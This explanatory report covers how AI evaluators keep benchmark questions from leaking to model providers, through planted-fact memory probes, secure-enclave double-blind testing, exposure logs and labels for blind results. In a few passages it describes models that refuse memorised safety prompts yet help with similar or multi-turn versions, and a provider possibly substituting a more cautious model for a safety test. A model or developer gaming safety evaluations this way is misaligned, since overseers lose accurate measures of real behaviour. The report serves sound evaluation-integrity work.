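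Some details suggested that the model had invented the notebook. The notebook's code loaded a tool from a software module that doesn't exist, and the notebook showed results after steps that should have crashed. But people also edit notebooks after running them, which leaves similar contradictions. Google couldn't reproduce the error and concluded that the model might have invented the text. As an outsider, hCaptcha had no original to compare the output with, so it couldn't tell whether the text was invented.

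Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) disclose a mix-up between customers. In September 2025, the company discovered a fault in Vertex AI that had sent some responses to the wrong recipients. The fault affected certain models from other companies, but not Gemini.

### Planting an invented fact

An evaluator can avoid hCaptcha's difficulty by planting the original text. The evaluator makes up a harmless fact unrelated to the test, such as "the lighthouse keeper at Ormsay Point owns 4,726 teaspoons", and tells it to the model in one session. The number should come from a random number generator with a range of 0 to 9,999, so that any guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A name would be a poor choice because models tend to invent the same few names, and a lucky match would look like a memory.

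The evaluator then asks for the number in several fresh sessions, with web search off:

| Where the evaluator asks | Which fact | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same account, memory on | The planted one | Right |
| Same account, memory off | The planted one | Wrong or "I don't know" |
| Another account, memory on | The planted one | Wrong or "I don't know" |
| New API call | The planted one | Wrong or "I don't know" |
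| Same account, memory on | One that the evaluator never sent | Wrong or "I don't know" |

The controls resemble those that Sun and colleagues used for caches. One account sent a text, a second account sent the same text, the first account sent it again, and the second account sent an unrelated text. They counted the cache as shared only if the second and third requests produced a match and the first and fourth did not. They also had to account for each probe writing its own text into the cache.

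The planted-fact test has a similar problem, because a product with memory may save the question and the model's wrong guess, then repeat that guess next time. In ChatGPT, the evaluator can avoid this by asking in temporary chats, choosing "Personalized" for the tests with memory on and "Unpersonalized" for the one with memory off. Waiting a day after planting is also sensible, since memories can take time to update.

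Planting one fact is not enough to test whether ChatGPT retains information between sessions, because it misses some facts even when memory is working. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figure for factual recall as 82.8 per cent in 2026, up from 67.9 per cent in 2025. An evaluator might plant ten facts, each with its own number. The evaluator should ask the model to remember half of them and put the rest inside something that looks like a test question, because people who test a chatbot don't ask it to remember the questions.

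### Reading the result

If the model gets the numbers right only in the original account with memory on, the memory feature is working as OpenAI describes. The evaluator should then assume that later sessions in that account can draw on questions typed into it earlier, and discard any scores from those sessions. Runs through a plain API are unaffected.

A right answer with memory off suggests that the setting doesn't cover everything, or that the number is still in a file or in the account's custom instructions. A right answer from another account would be much more serious. Before accusing the provider, the evaluator should check whether the two accounts share a workspace, a project or an inbox, and then repeat the test with new facts. The chance of guessing at least two of ten numbers is about 1 in 2 million, so luck would be an unlikely explanation.

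If the model gets nothing right even in the original account with memory on, the test is inconclusive. The product may not have saved the facts, or may not have retrieved them as relevant to the question, so wrong answers elsewhere can't show whether memory can cross between accounts.

When the original account does recall the facts, wrong answers on another account are limited evidence against a leak between accounts. If ten attempts on the other account all fail, evaluators can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a leak that would show up at least 26 per cent of the time. If 100 attempts all fail, that threshold falls to about 3 per cent. Either test would probably miss a rare fault like the one at Google Cloud.

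The test also can't show whether the provider will train on what it received. But the evaluator can keep the list and reuse the numbers as canaries by asking the provider's next model for them through a plain API call.

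## Trials that keep the questions hidden from the provider

An encrypted test is meant to keep the provider from ever receiving the questions, whereas evaluators use planted facts and other probes to look for traces after the provider has received them. The evaluator sends the questions, and the provider sends the model's weights, to a machine that neither can read. The machine runs the test and returns the results. In 2026 Google and several partners did this with a commercial model for the first time. The method made an accidental leak much less likely, but the evaluators still had to trust Google in some important ways.

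### How a secure enclave works

An ordinary server decrypts each question it receives, so whoever controls the server can read the question in its memory. A secure enclave keeps the data encrypted in memory too. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor and that no software can read these numbers. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud company that inspected the memory would find only encrypted data.

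The enclave also has to prove what software it is running, a step called attestation, because even with encryption, that software could send the questions to the provider. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the next layer before handing over to it. The hash is a number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a key derived from its built-in secrets, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

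The evaluator includes a random number in its request for this report and checks that the signed report contains it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses that key to make sure the questions go to the enclave it has just checked.

A fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what the program does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same fingerprint. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code produces an identical program every time. Evaluators don't have to rebuild the program themselves, because every honest person who does so gets the same fingerprint, and a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

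### The steps of a double-blind test

An enclave normally protects one customer from a cloud company. A test of a commercial model has two parties with secrets to protect from each other, and both of them bring code as well as data. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The provider and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
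2. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and compares them with the expected ones.
3. If their code has to fit together, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model that accepts the same kind of request.
4. The provider uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code for the test. The encrypted connections end inside the enclave.
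5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should have them, or to both.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The code reviewed in step 5 may contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each party black out the sensitive parts. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model works, but has good reason to believe that the hidden code can't copy the questions to the provider.

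The choice in step 6 also matters because models often restate a question while answering it, so a provider that received the full answers could reconstruct much of the test.

### Two forerunners from 2024

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal that OpenMined held in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither organisation used anything secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using Nvidia's H100, the first graphics chip (GPU) to support this kind of protection.

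The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96 per cent of the time preparing and approving the computation. A real test would have far more than five questions, but preparation and approval needn't take longer as questions are added, because the reviewers read the code and not the data. They would take longer with more complex code, and GPT-2's code was public and simple.

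*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes private testing as a general remedy for contamination and describes a platform for it built at Microsoft Research India. Users can choose to trust the provider, the owner of the questions or a third party. If they trust none of these, they can use an enclave or secure multi-party computation. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides' computers work out the result together by exchanging messages that look random to anyone who reads them. Its secrecy depends on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

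Rajore and colleagues measured the cost of these methods with Llama 2 7B on a set of 5,153 short texts. The times for the whole set follow from their times per text:

| Method | Time per text | Time for the whole set | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 0.053 seconds | About 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | About 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

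The enclave added about 1 per cent to the running time here, but more than 17 per cent for BERT-Base, a much smaller model. These figures are rough because the team timed only ten samples for each.

They call the overhead of multi-party computation "tractable", which is fair for a small model and short texts. It would be much harder to manage with a large model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Both sides also need to know the model's architecture, which the leading companies tend to treat as a trade secret. For commercial models, an enclave is more realistic.

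### The Gemini pilot

Isaac and colleagues announced the Google pilot on 27 August 2026. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on a single H100 in Google's own cloud.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test, a pilot using prompts from AILuminate. This benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures whether models give harmful answers. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, and the pilot used some that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

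AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the Gemini model's answers and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Judging by hand also avoided the common mistake of sending both to a second company's model for marking. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

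Trask and colleagues describe the set-up of the AVERI test in some detail, but they do not report scores for either test, the number of prompts used or the length of the runs. Google's announcement and OpenMined's account give no scores either. The paper is therefore good evidence that two organisations can run such a test on a commercial model, but it does not show how safely Gemini behaved.

It also can't show whether contamination inflated Gemini's earlier results. MLCommons could investigate that by comparing the model's score on the reserve prompts with its score on the official private prompts, which hosted models have presumably received before. The two sets would have to be equally hard.

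The enclave made little difference to whether this test was blind. No model had processed the reserve prompts before, and Google had already fixed the weights, so a run through the ordinary API would also have been blind. The benefit is that evaluators can test the next Gemini model on the same prompts without Google having received them. This is valuable for a safety test because a model trained on the prompts could refuse those exact requests but still answer similar ones.

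### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues write that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, the same company AVERI wanted to keep the prompts from. This overlap is more serious because, as *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed, someone with physical access to the server can defeat the protection and forge an attestation. Chip manufacturers say their products aren't designed to prevent this.

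Google would have had to attack a machine in its own data centre to exploit this, and nothing suggests that it did. Using another company's cloud, as in the 2024 rehearsal, would remove the overlap. But Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.

According to the paper, the pilot also depended on Google in other ways. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on the company under test to confirm what the machine was running. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody else can reproduce an individual build, because each one requires private signing keys.

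The most important gap was in the code that ran Gemini. Running the model entirely on public software would have required more engineering work than the project could take on, so Google used some proprietary code, which AVERI accepted knowing that it could neither inspect the code nor check it against the approved list. Code that runs a model has to handle the decrypted prompts. Attestation can show that nobody swapped this code, but it can't show that the code was harmless.

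Even code that everyone can inspect may have flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at companies that sell access to models inside enclaves. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, attackers exploited flaws in the company's own software and in public software running inside the enclave. In the second case, the hardware worked as designed, and volunteer reviewers had already noticed part of the problem without realising how an attacker could use it.

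Evaluators can't inspect the weights in the enclave, so they also need some assurance that the weights belong to the model customers use. A provider could load a more cautious version for a safety test. AVERI could check by sending some of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and the ordinary API and comparing the answers. Large differences would need an explanation, though a close match on public prompts wouldn't completely rule out a substitution.

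Because of these gaps, the pilot falls slightly short of the "cryptographic guarantees" that Trask and colleagues claim for it. It was still a real improvement on a provider's promise not to keep the prompts. The prompts should never have reached an ordinary log, so a leak would probably have required a deliberate attack or a serious software flaw.

### Speed, size and paperwork

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5 per cent. They took this figure from a 2023 post on the technical blog of Nvidia, which sells the chips, and did not measure it in the pilot.

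In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a newer chip, the B200, by running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the amount of text the machine could process by about 1 to 3 per cent when they had configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent when they hadn't. The chips still did their calculations at full speed. The extra time went into encrypting the data and commands that passed between the processor and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

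An evaluator can accept either figure, since even a 40 per cent loss of speed would only lengthen a one-hour test to an hour and forty minutes. The loss would matter far more to a company that wanted to protect all its customers' traffic this way.

Model size is a bigger limitation. The pilot's H100 has 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips for its weights alone, and Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond that. Asad and Grunseid did protect models of up to 397 billion parameters on one machine with eight B200s, but they didn't measure a model spread over several machines, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

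People were still the pilot's main bottleneck, as in 2024. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were the slowest part, but don't say how many hours they took. Evaluators who have to negotiate each test separately are unlikely to test every new model this way. Trask and colleagues hope that standard software will eventually make the checks as simple as something like a web browser's padlock, which shows that a connection is secure without users having to read the certificates.

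### Downloaded weights and NIST's closed testing

Running a downloaded model on the evaluator's own computer is simpler than using an enclave and protects the questions better, because no other company's hardware is involved. The evaluator can also inspect the model and repeat the test at any time. But the provider has to trust the evaluator to run the model correctly, as Rajore and colleagues point out. An enclave can give both sides evidence that the agreed code produced the answers. In the AVERI test, this evidence would not have covered the score, because AVERI's staff judged the answers outside the enclave.

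NIST acts as a neutral host in its closed testing programme. Other organisations can supply the unpublished data and the tasks, and NIST publishes the results on a leaderboard. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. Data suppliers and model providers don't have to review each other's code, but both have to trust NIST with what they submit.

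| Method | Who else could read the questions | Who else could copy the weights | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The provider | Nobody | The questions are exposed |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | Everybody | The model must be open |
| NIST's closed testing | NIST | NIST | Developers must submit their models |
| Enclave | Nobody, if the hardware and code are sound | Nobody, on the same condition | Code review and legal agreements |

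NIST's method should suit universities and smaller companies, and perhaps developers who trust a government agency more than a private evaluator. It has the same difficulty as any arrangement in which the weights leave the company. It is also still small. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tests all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The evaluation period began in August 2026. NIST warns that a model's results on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to others.

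NIST is also exploring enclaves. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has announced a research agreement with OpenMined on testing with confidential models and data (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

### Other companies since August

By early December 2026, no other leading developer appeared to have announced a double-blind test of its own model. OpenAI has come closest with Private Inference, a product for business customers that processes their prompts inside protected hardware. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed trial of the product on 25 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical details, the participating customers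 or the launch date.

Private Inference could be more useful to evaluators than another pilot. If OpenAI offered it for its best models, an evaluator could check an attestation and send sealed questions much as it does now, without negotiating a joint project. The evaluator would still need to know who can inspect the code, and what happens when OpenAI's automatic misuse checks flag a prompt, since a test like AILuminate consists largely of prompts that should be flagged. Miller reports that Anthropic has also published a white paper on private inference, but publishing one doesn't commit Anthropic to letting evaluators use the technology.

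Smaller companies and researchers are working on related tools. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine passes checks chosen by the model's developer. This might make developers more willing to send a model to an evaluator's machine, although a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has stolen the signing key. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting outsiders study a model's internal computations inside an enclave, which could reveal abilities that the model doesn't show in its answers. That part of the proposal still has to be built and tested.

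### What hiding the questions can't fix

A sealed test can contain many mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to find. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an auditor check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the questions were faulty, an auditor who checked 100 of them would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding no faults (0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent). The auditor has to see those 100 questions, so one more person could leak them.

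A dishonest evaluator might show the auditor good questions and use bad ones in the test. To prevent this, the evaluator first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each question, which fixes the question's wording without revealing it. The auditor then picks which questions to see. The enclave can later check that the questions in the test match the commitments.

An audit of this kind would probably have revealed that FrontierMath had errors. About a third of the problems were flagged as faulty, and a random sample of 20 would miss all of the faulty ones only about once in 3,300 attempts. But the auditor also has to recognise an error when they see it, which is difficult in research mathematics, and Epoch AI's review came about 18 months after it announced the test.

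Questions without errors can still measure the wrong thing. A model might refuse every harmful request in AILuminate but help with the same requests when users spread them over long conversations. Neither attestation nor an audit of individual questions would reveal that. Evaluators would need evidence that the scores predict how the model behaves in ordinary use, and they could publish this evidence, as the College Board does for the SAT.

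An enclave also can't undo earlier exposure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already received ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, so even if ARC Prize ran them in an enclave tomorrow, those companies' next models could still have learned them from old logs. The enclave would only prevent new copies. MLCommons could run a properly sealed test because it had kept some prompts away from every model. An evaluator without such a reserve would have to write new questions first.

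## Choosing which models to test after exposure

Few evaluators have a reserve of unused prompts like MLCommons'. The rest must decide which later models they can still test on questions that some companies have already received. Score comparisons and probes seldom settle this, but evaluators can make most of the decision by comparing their records of who received which questions, and when, with the models' release dates.

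### The exposure log

An exposure log has an entry for every batch of test material that leaves the evaluator's computers. In the earlier example, an evaluator sent 200 sealed questions to company A in March to test a snapshot that A had finished in January. Suppose the evaluator had first tried 12 of the questions in A's web console, and then had a model from company B mark the answers. The log would look like this:

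| Date | Recipient | What it received | Route | Terms | Search and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A | 12 questions | Web console | 30 days' storage, no training | Both off |
| 10 March | A | 200 questions, five copies each | API | Zero data retention, no training | Both off |
| 11 March | B | 200 questions, the answer key, the A model's answers | API, for grading | 30 days' storage, no training | Both off |

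Each log entry also needs the account and the exact model version. The evaluator should save a dated copy of the terms, since providers revise them. Anthropic changed its rules for Claude Fable at least twice in 2026. Recording question numbers instead of the questions makes the log safe to share with an auditor.

The log should be based on the requests the evaluator's scripts sent, not the answers that came back. Artificial Analysis retries a failed API call up to 30 times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a provider could hold many copies of a question the evaluator never got an answer to. ARC Prize Foundation often tests a model at several reasoning levels, sending the puzzles again for each one.

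The log should also include companies that supply neither the model nor the grader. Artificial Analysis runs most of its agent tests on machines rented from E2B, which therefore handles the task files. When ARC Prize Foundation verifies an outside researcher's program, it expects the program to use a commercial computing service such as Modal. The foundation first checks that the code doesn't log the puzzles or call unknown APIs.

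### Which later models are still blind

In October, the evaluator wants to reuse the 200 questions. A result is blind if the evaluator can show from its own records that neither the model nor its developer had the questions in time to use them. It is conditionally blind if showing this also requires an assumption that the evaluator can't check, and not blind if the developer received the questions before it released the model.

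| Model tested in October | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A's January snapshot, through A's API again | Conditionally blind | The weights predate the test, but only A can confirm that it still serves the same system |
| A's next model, released in September | Not blind | A received the questions six months earlier |
| B's next model, released in August | Not blind | B received the questions and the answers |
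| C's model, released in July, through a reseller | Conditionally blind | C has no entry in the log, but the questions could have spread from A or B |
| Open weights downloaded in February, run offline | Blind | The file predates the first exposure, and the model can't reach anything outside the computer |

The condition on A's January snapshot is easy to meet if the evaluator uses a plain API call, turns search off and checks the version identifier. The retest also serves as a control. If the snapshot solved 40 per cent of the questions in March and solves 55 per cent in October, something other than its training must have changed, and the evaluator should find out what before testing anything else from A.

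Zero data retention makes training on the questions much less likely, which is a good reason to take the score of A's September model seriously, but it doesn't change the model's label. Calling the result conditionally blind would give A the same label as C, which never received the questions, and hide the most important difference between them, though one could defend the label by treating the contract as the condition. Zero data retention did not cover the 12 questions from the web console, so the evaluator should also report A's score on the other 188.

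B's August model is the worst candidate of the five, since B had the answer key and was allowed to store it for 30 days. But the B model that did the grading already existed in March, so the evaluator can still test it as validly as A's January snapshot.

Testing C's model through a reseller exposes the questions to the reseller and to whoever hosts the model, which may or may not be C. If the evaluator can't establish where the requests went, the log should list the reseller, the host and C, and a test of C's next model would then not be blind.

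The open model is blind because it predates the exposure, and running it offline only prevents further exposure. If A published the weights of its September model and the evaluator ran them on a disconnected computer, the result would still not be blind.

### Can the questions spread from one company to another?

Companies sometimes train models on text written by other companies' models, so C might have picked up the questions without receiving them from the evaluator. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Nectar, a widely used public dataset. Its prompts come partly from collections of people's chatbot conversations, and each prompt has seven answers, mostly from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral models. If a researcher shared a conversation that contained a sealed question, the question could end up in a dataset like this with several attempted answers, and any company could then train on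 it.

Questions sent through a private API account are much less likely to spread. C would normally train on the answers A's model gives to C's own prompts, which wouldn't include the evaluator's questions. A sealed question could reach C this way only if A had trained a model on it, which had a 4 per cent chance in the invented figures used earlier, and that model then reproduced the question in text that C collected. The risk to C's model is therefore small unless someone has published or passed on the logs.

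The risk is much greater if C built its model by fine-tuning weights that A or B had published. Those weights may already contain the questions, so C's model should get the same label as the model it came from. Companies don't always disclose which model they started from, but if the evaluator put a different random number in each provider's prompts, it can check whether C's model has memorized A's or B's number.

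### What ARC Prize, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis do

The ARC Prize Foundation would test A's September model on its semi-private puzzles if A had agreed to zero data retention. To limit the damage from any leak, it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that the results people care about most come from newer puzzles. It also declines some test requests, partly to limit exposure, and warns providers not to use its tests as a development tool. It keeps the fully private set for its prize competition.

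Replacing the puzzles once a year may be too slow for the current pace of model releases. ARC Prize has published ARC-AGI-2 scores for four Anthropic models released between June and November 2026. If Anthropic kept and trained on the puzzles after one of these tests, several affected models could be released before the yearly replacement.

For commercial models, ARC Prize Foundation also requires the company to earn more than $10 million a month from its API. The idea is that a company with many paying customers has to build a model that works well in general, not just on ARC. This rule probably keeps out small companies that only want a high score to publicize. It is less convincing as protection against large companies, which have paying customers but also the most to gain from publicizing a high score.

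Scale AI's first-encounter rule from 2024 is stricter. It would exclude A's September model because A had already received the prompts, unless Scale AI made an exception for a major launch and greyed the model out. Scale AI planned to refresh its prompts several times a year, which would have made the rule less restrictive by giving every developer another first encounter with each new set.

The rule was still on the company's leaderboard site, Scale Labs, in autumn 2026, but without the exception. Yet several of the site's rankings included successive models from one developer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 were second and third on a test of restructuring code, and Meta's Muse models were in the top three places on a finance test. This doesn't prove that Scale AI broke its rule, because the site combines private and public test sets. On a public set, a model's first encounter with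 the questions means little, since anyone can download them. But Scale Labs states the rule for its leaderboards in general, so readers can't easily tell which scores it covers.

Artificial Analysis deals with contamination mainly by moving away from public tests. In the September version of its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, it doubled the share of private material to 40 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) said this would make the index harder for AI companies to game. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that the share rose to 60 per cent in version 5, released on 28 October.

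The 60 per cent is a share of the weighting, not of the questions, and it includes tests whose questions are public but whose answers are hidden. The published weights reach that figure if one counts these five tests:

| Test | What it covers | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 15% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
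| CritPt | Hard physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| AutomationBench | Work across business apps | 657 | 5% |

"Private" here means that the material isn't on the web. Providers still receive the prompts whenever Artificial Analysis tests a hosted model. Some may receive more, because Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark AA-Briefcase. Each grading prompt contains the task, the submitted work and one item from the marking guide. The same model always marks a given item, so each company should receive only about a third of the marking guide, but it also receives every competitor's work marked against those items. Keeping the questions private therefore protects the index well against training on public copies, but much less well against provider exposure.

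The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12 after the change. This may be because the change removed inflated scores from the index, as IT之家 suggests. But version 5 also gave much more weight to tasks in which models work as agents, and the open models may be worse at those. Separating the two explanations would require public and private questions of the same kind.

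### Making a sealed set last

Testing any of a company's models exposes the questions to that company, so they are no longer sealed for any of its later models. Debugging a script on A's smallest model exposes them as much as testing its largest. An open model run on the evaluator's own computer keeps the questions private and works just as well for finding bugs.

Once the script works, the evaluator should test all the hosted models it cares about within a few days. Sculley and colleagues recommend testing models in parallel because the questions are then new to all of them. The order of testing hardly matters if the models are already on sale, but the choice of week matters more. If a provider is likely to release a much better model in April, a test in March uses up the questions on the weaker model.

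An evaluator can also shuffle the 200 questions, divide them into four parts of 50 and use a new part for each round of testing. The questions then stay blind for four rounds, but each score is less precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the model's accuracy and *n* the number of questions. At 50 per cent accuracy it is 3.5 points for 200 questions and 7.1 points for 50.

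Comparisons between models suffer even more when the models answered different questions, because none of the chance error cancels. The table again assumes a correlation of 0.6 between two models' successes on the same questions:

| Comparison between two models | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Both answer all 200 questions | 3.2 points |
| Both answer the same 50 | 6.3 points |
| Each answers a different 50 | 10 points |

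All the models in one round should therefore get the same part. To compare models from different rounds, the evaluator can run an open model offline on all 200 questions, which exposes none of them and shows whether one part is harder than another. With the same correlation, adjusting for the open model's results would reduce the 10 points to about 8. That is still too imprecise to detect most differences between successive models, so splitting a set this small makes sense mainly when blindness matters more than precision.

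An evaluator who wants 200 fresh questions in each of four rounds needs 800. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives some idea of the cost. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed to a set that initially had 2,700 public questions plus a private reserve. The prize money came to at most about $185 per question, so the 600 questions for the three later rounds might cost up to about $110,000. The organisers also needed reviewers with graduate degrees.

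Writing extra questions at the start is better than replacing exposed ones later. Repeating the Humanity's Last Exam filter with today's models would produce much harder questions, so a drop in scores could come from the added difficulty rather than the loss of memorised answers.

The organisers avoided this problem by holding back private questions "of equal quality and difficulty" from the same process. But Scale Labs reports that in September 2026 they released an updated version, replacing some of the easy public questions with harder ones from the reserve. If they chose the hardest ones, the remaining reserve is now easier than it was. A model that had memorised public questions might then score about the same on both sets, and comparing the scores would not reveal the memorisation. Moving a random sample would have kept the reserve representative.

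Some contests avoid the need for a reserve by asking questions whose answers don't exist yet. Sculley and colleagues describe the Konwinski Prize, whose organisers freeze the submitted programs for three months and then test them on software bugs that people reported in the meantime. In another contest, CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. This is excellent protection, but it requires a steady supply of new answers, and the evaluator has to wait for them. Sculley and colleagues have an interest in recommending contests, since Kaggle hosts them.

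Local grading is the cheapest way to keep the answer key from a second company. AutomationBench needs no language model as a judge because a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in the simulated apps without breaking anything, according to Artificial Analysis. For written answers, the evaluator can use its own staff or an open model running offline. An open model may make more marking mistakes than the best commercial ones, so a person should check a sample. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce models' bias towards work from their own family. That aim is sensible, but it gives three companies parts of the marking guide.

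Enclaves could preserve a set for much longer than any of these measures, but for now they require the provider's cooperation and a lot of legal work. They are probably worth the effort for a set of dangerous prompts that is expensive to replace, but not for a quick ranking of 20 models.

### Exclusion or tolerance

Supporters of strict exclusion think an evaluator should give up the long series of scores to protect the claim that the test was blind. Sculley and colleagues argue that a contract against logging depends on the provider keeping its policy and every researcher who handles the data following the rules without error. They would treat each result as a measurement at one point in time and prefer a series of new tests to one that everybody reuses.

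Strict exclusion limits a test set to one blind round per company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, and the same questions could have measured only the first. Exclusion can also make a ranking misleading, because a company that took the test early with a weak model would keep that score, while a rival that waited would be represented by its best model. If the evaluator rejects the terms, the leading model may be missing from the results, as Fable 5 was from ARC Prize's in June.

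A common scale can recover some of the lost comparisons. IT之家 reports that, alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a Progress Index that places the main language models since November 2022 on one scale, despite changes in the tests. Such scales usually depend on models tested on both an old test and a new one. If exposure had inflated those models' scores on the old test, the new test would look harder than it is, and later models would get too much credit for doing well on it. The models used to link two tests should therefore be blind on both.

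Tolerating exposure under a contract lets the evaluator continue the original series and include every important model. This seems reasonable for the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, because there is no public evidence that a provider with a zero-retention agreement has trained on them, and a somewhat inflated score would do limited harm. The case is much weaker for a safety test used to decide whether a company may release a model, because the company has a strong reason to want a particular result and a mistake could be serious.

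Most evaluators would do best to keep running the old series, clearly mark exposed models, and add a small set of fresh questions in each round. Scale AI's greyed-out entries are a good example of such a mark. Comparing scores on 200 old questions and 50 matched new ones would have at least a four-in-five chance of detecting inflation only if the inflation was about 22 points or more. That would catch heavy training on the test, but not a modest benefit. If a decision requires a blind result, the evaluator should use the score on the fresh questions and accept the wider margin of error.

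### How to report an exposed result

The report should state who received what, when and on what terms, and leave the reader to judge how much that matters. For A's September model, the note could read:

> A received 12 of the 200 questions on 2 March, under terms that allowed it to store them for 30 days. It received all 200, without the answers, on 10 March, under a contract that barred it from storing them or training on them. A released this model in September, so the result is not blind. The model scored 4 points higher on these questions than on 50 new ones (95 per cent interval: −11 to +19), which neither shows nor rules out a benefit from exposure. The evaluator could not inspect A's training data.

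B's note has to mention the answer key, even though B might be surprised to find itself in the report:

> B received the questions and the answer key on 11 March, when one of its models graded another company's answers. B could store them for 30 days but had agreed not to train on them. B released this model in August, so the result is not blind.

For C, the note should give the assumption that makes the result conditional:

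The evaluator had not sent C the questions before this test. But C released this model after A and B had received them, so the result is blind only if the questions did not reach C from either company. The evaluator also used a reseller, which may have passed the questions to C.

If a ranking has room for only a few words, the evaluator can write "Not blind: A received the questions in March" and link to the full note. "Leaked" and "contaminated" are worse labels because readers will think the model learned the questions. "No evidence of contamination" can mislead in the other direction unless the evaluator says what it checked, because readers may assume a thorough search when there was none.

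Accusations of misconduct need a separate process. If ARC Prize Foundation has reason to believe that someone targeted its evaluation sets or manipulated results, it investigates and consults its panel of outside academics. It can then remove the scores, announce that they are invalid and bar the company from future tests. Receiving the questions through an ordinary test does not trigger this process.
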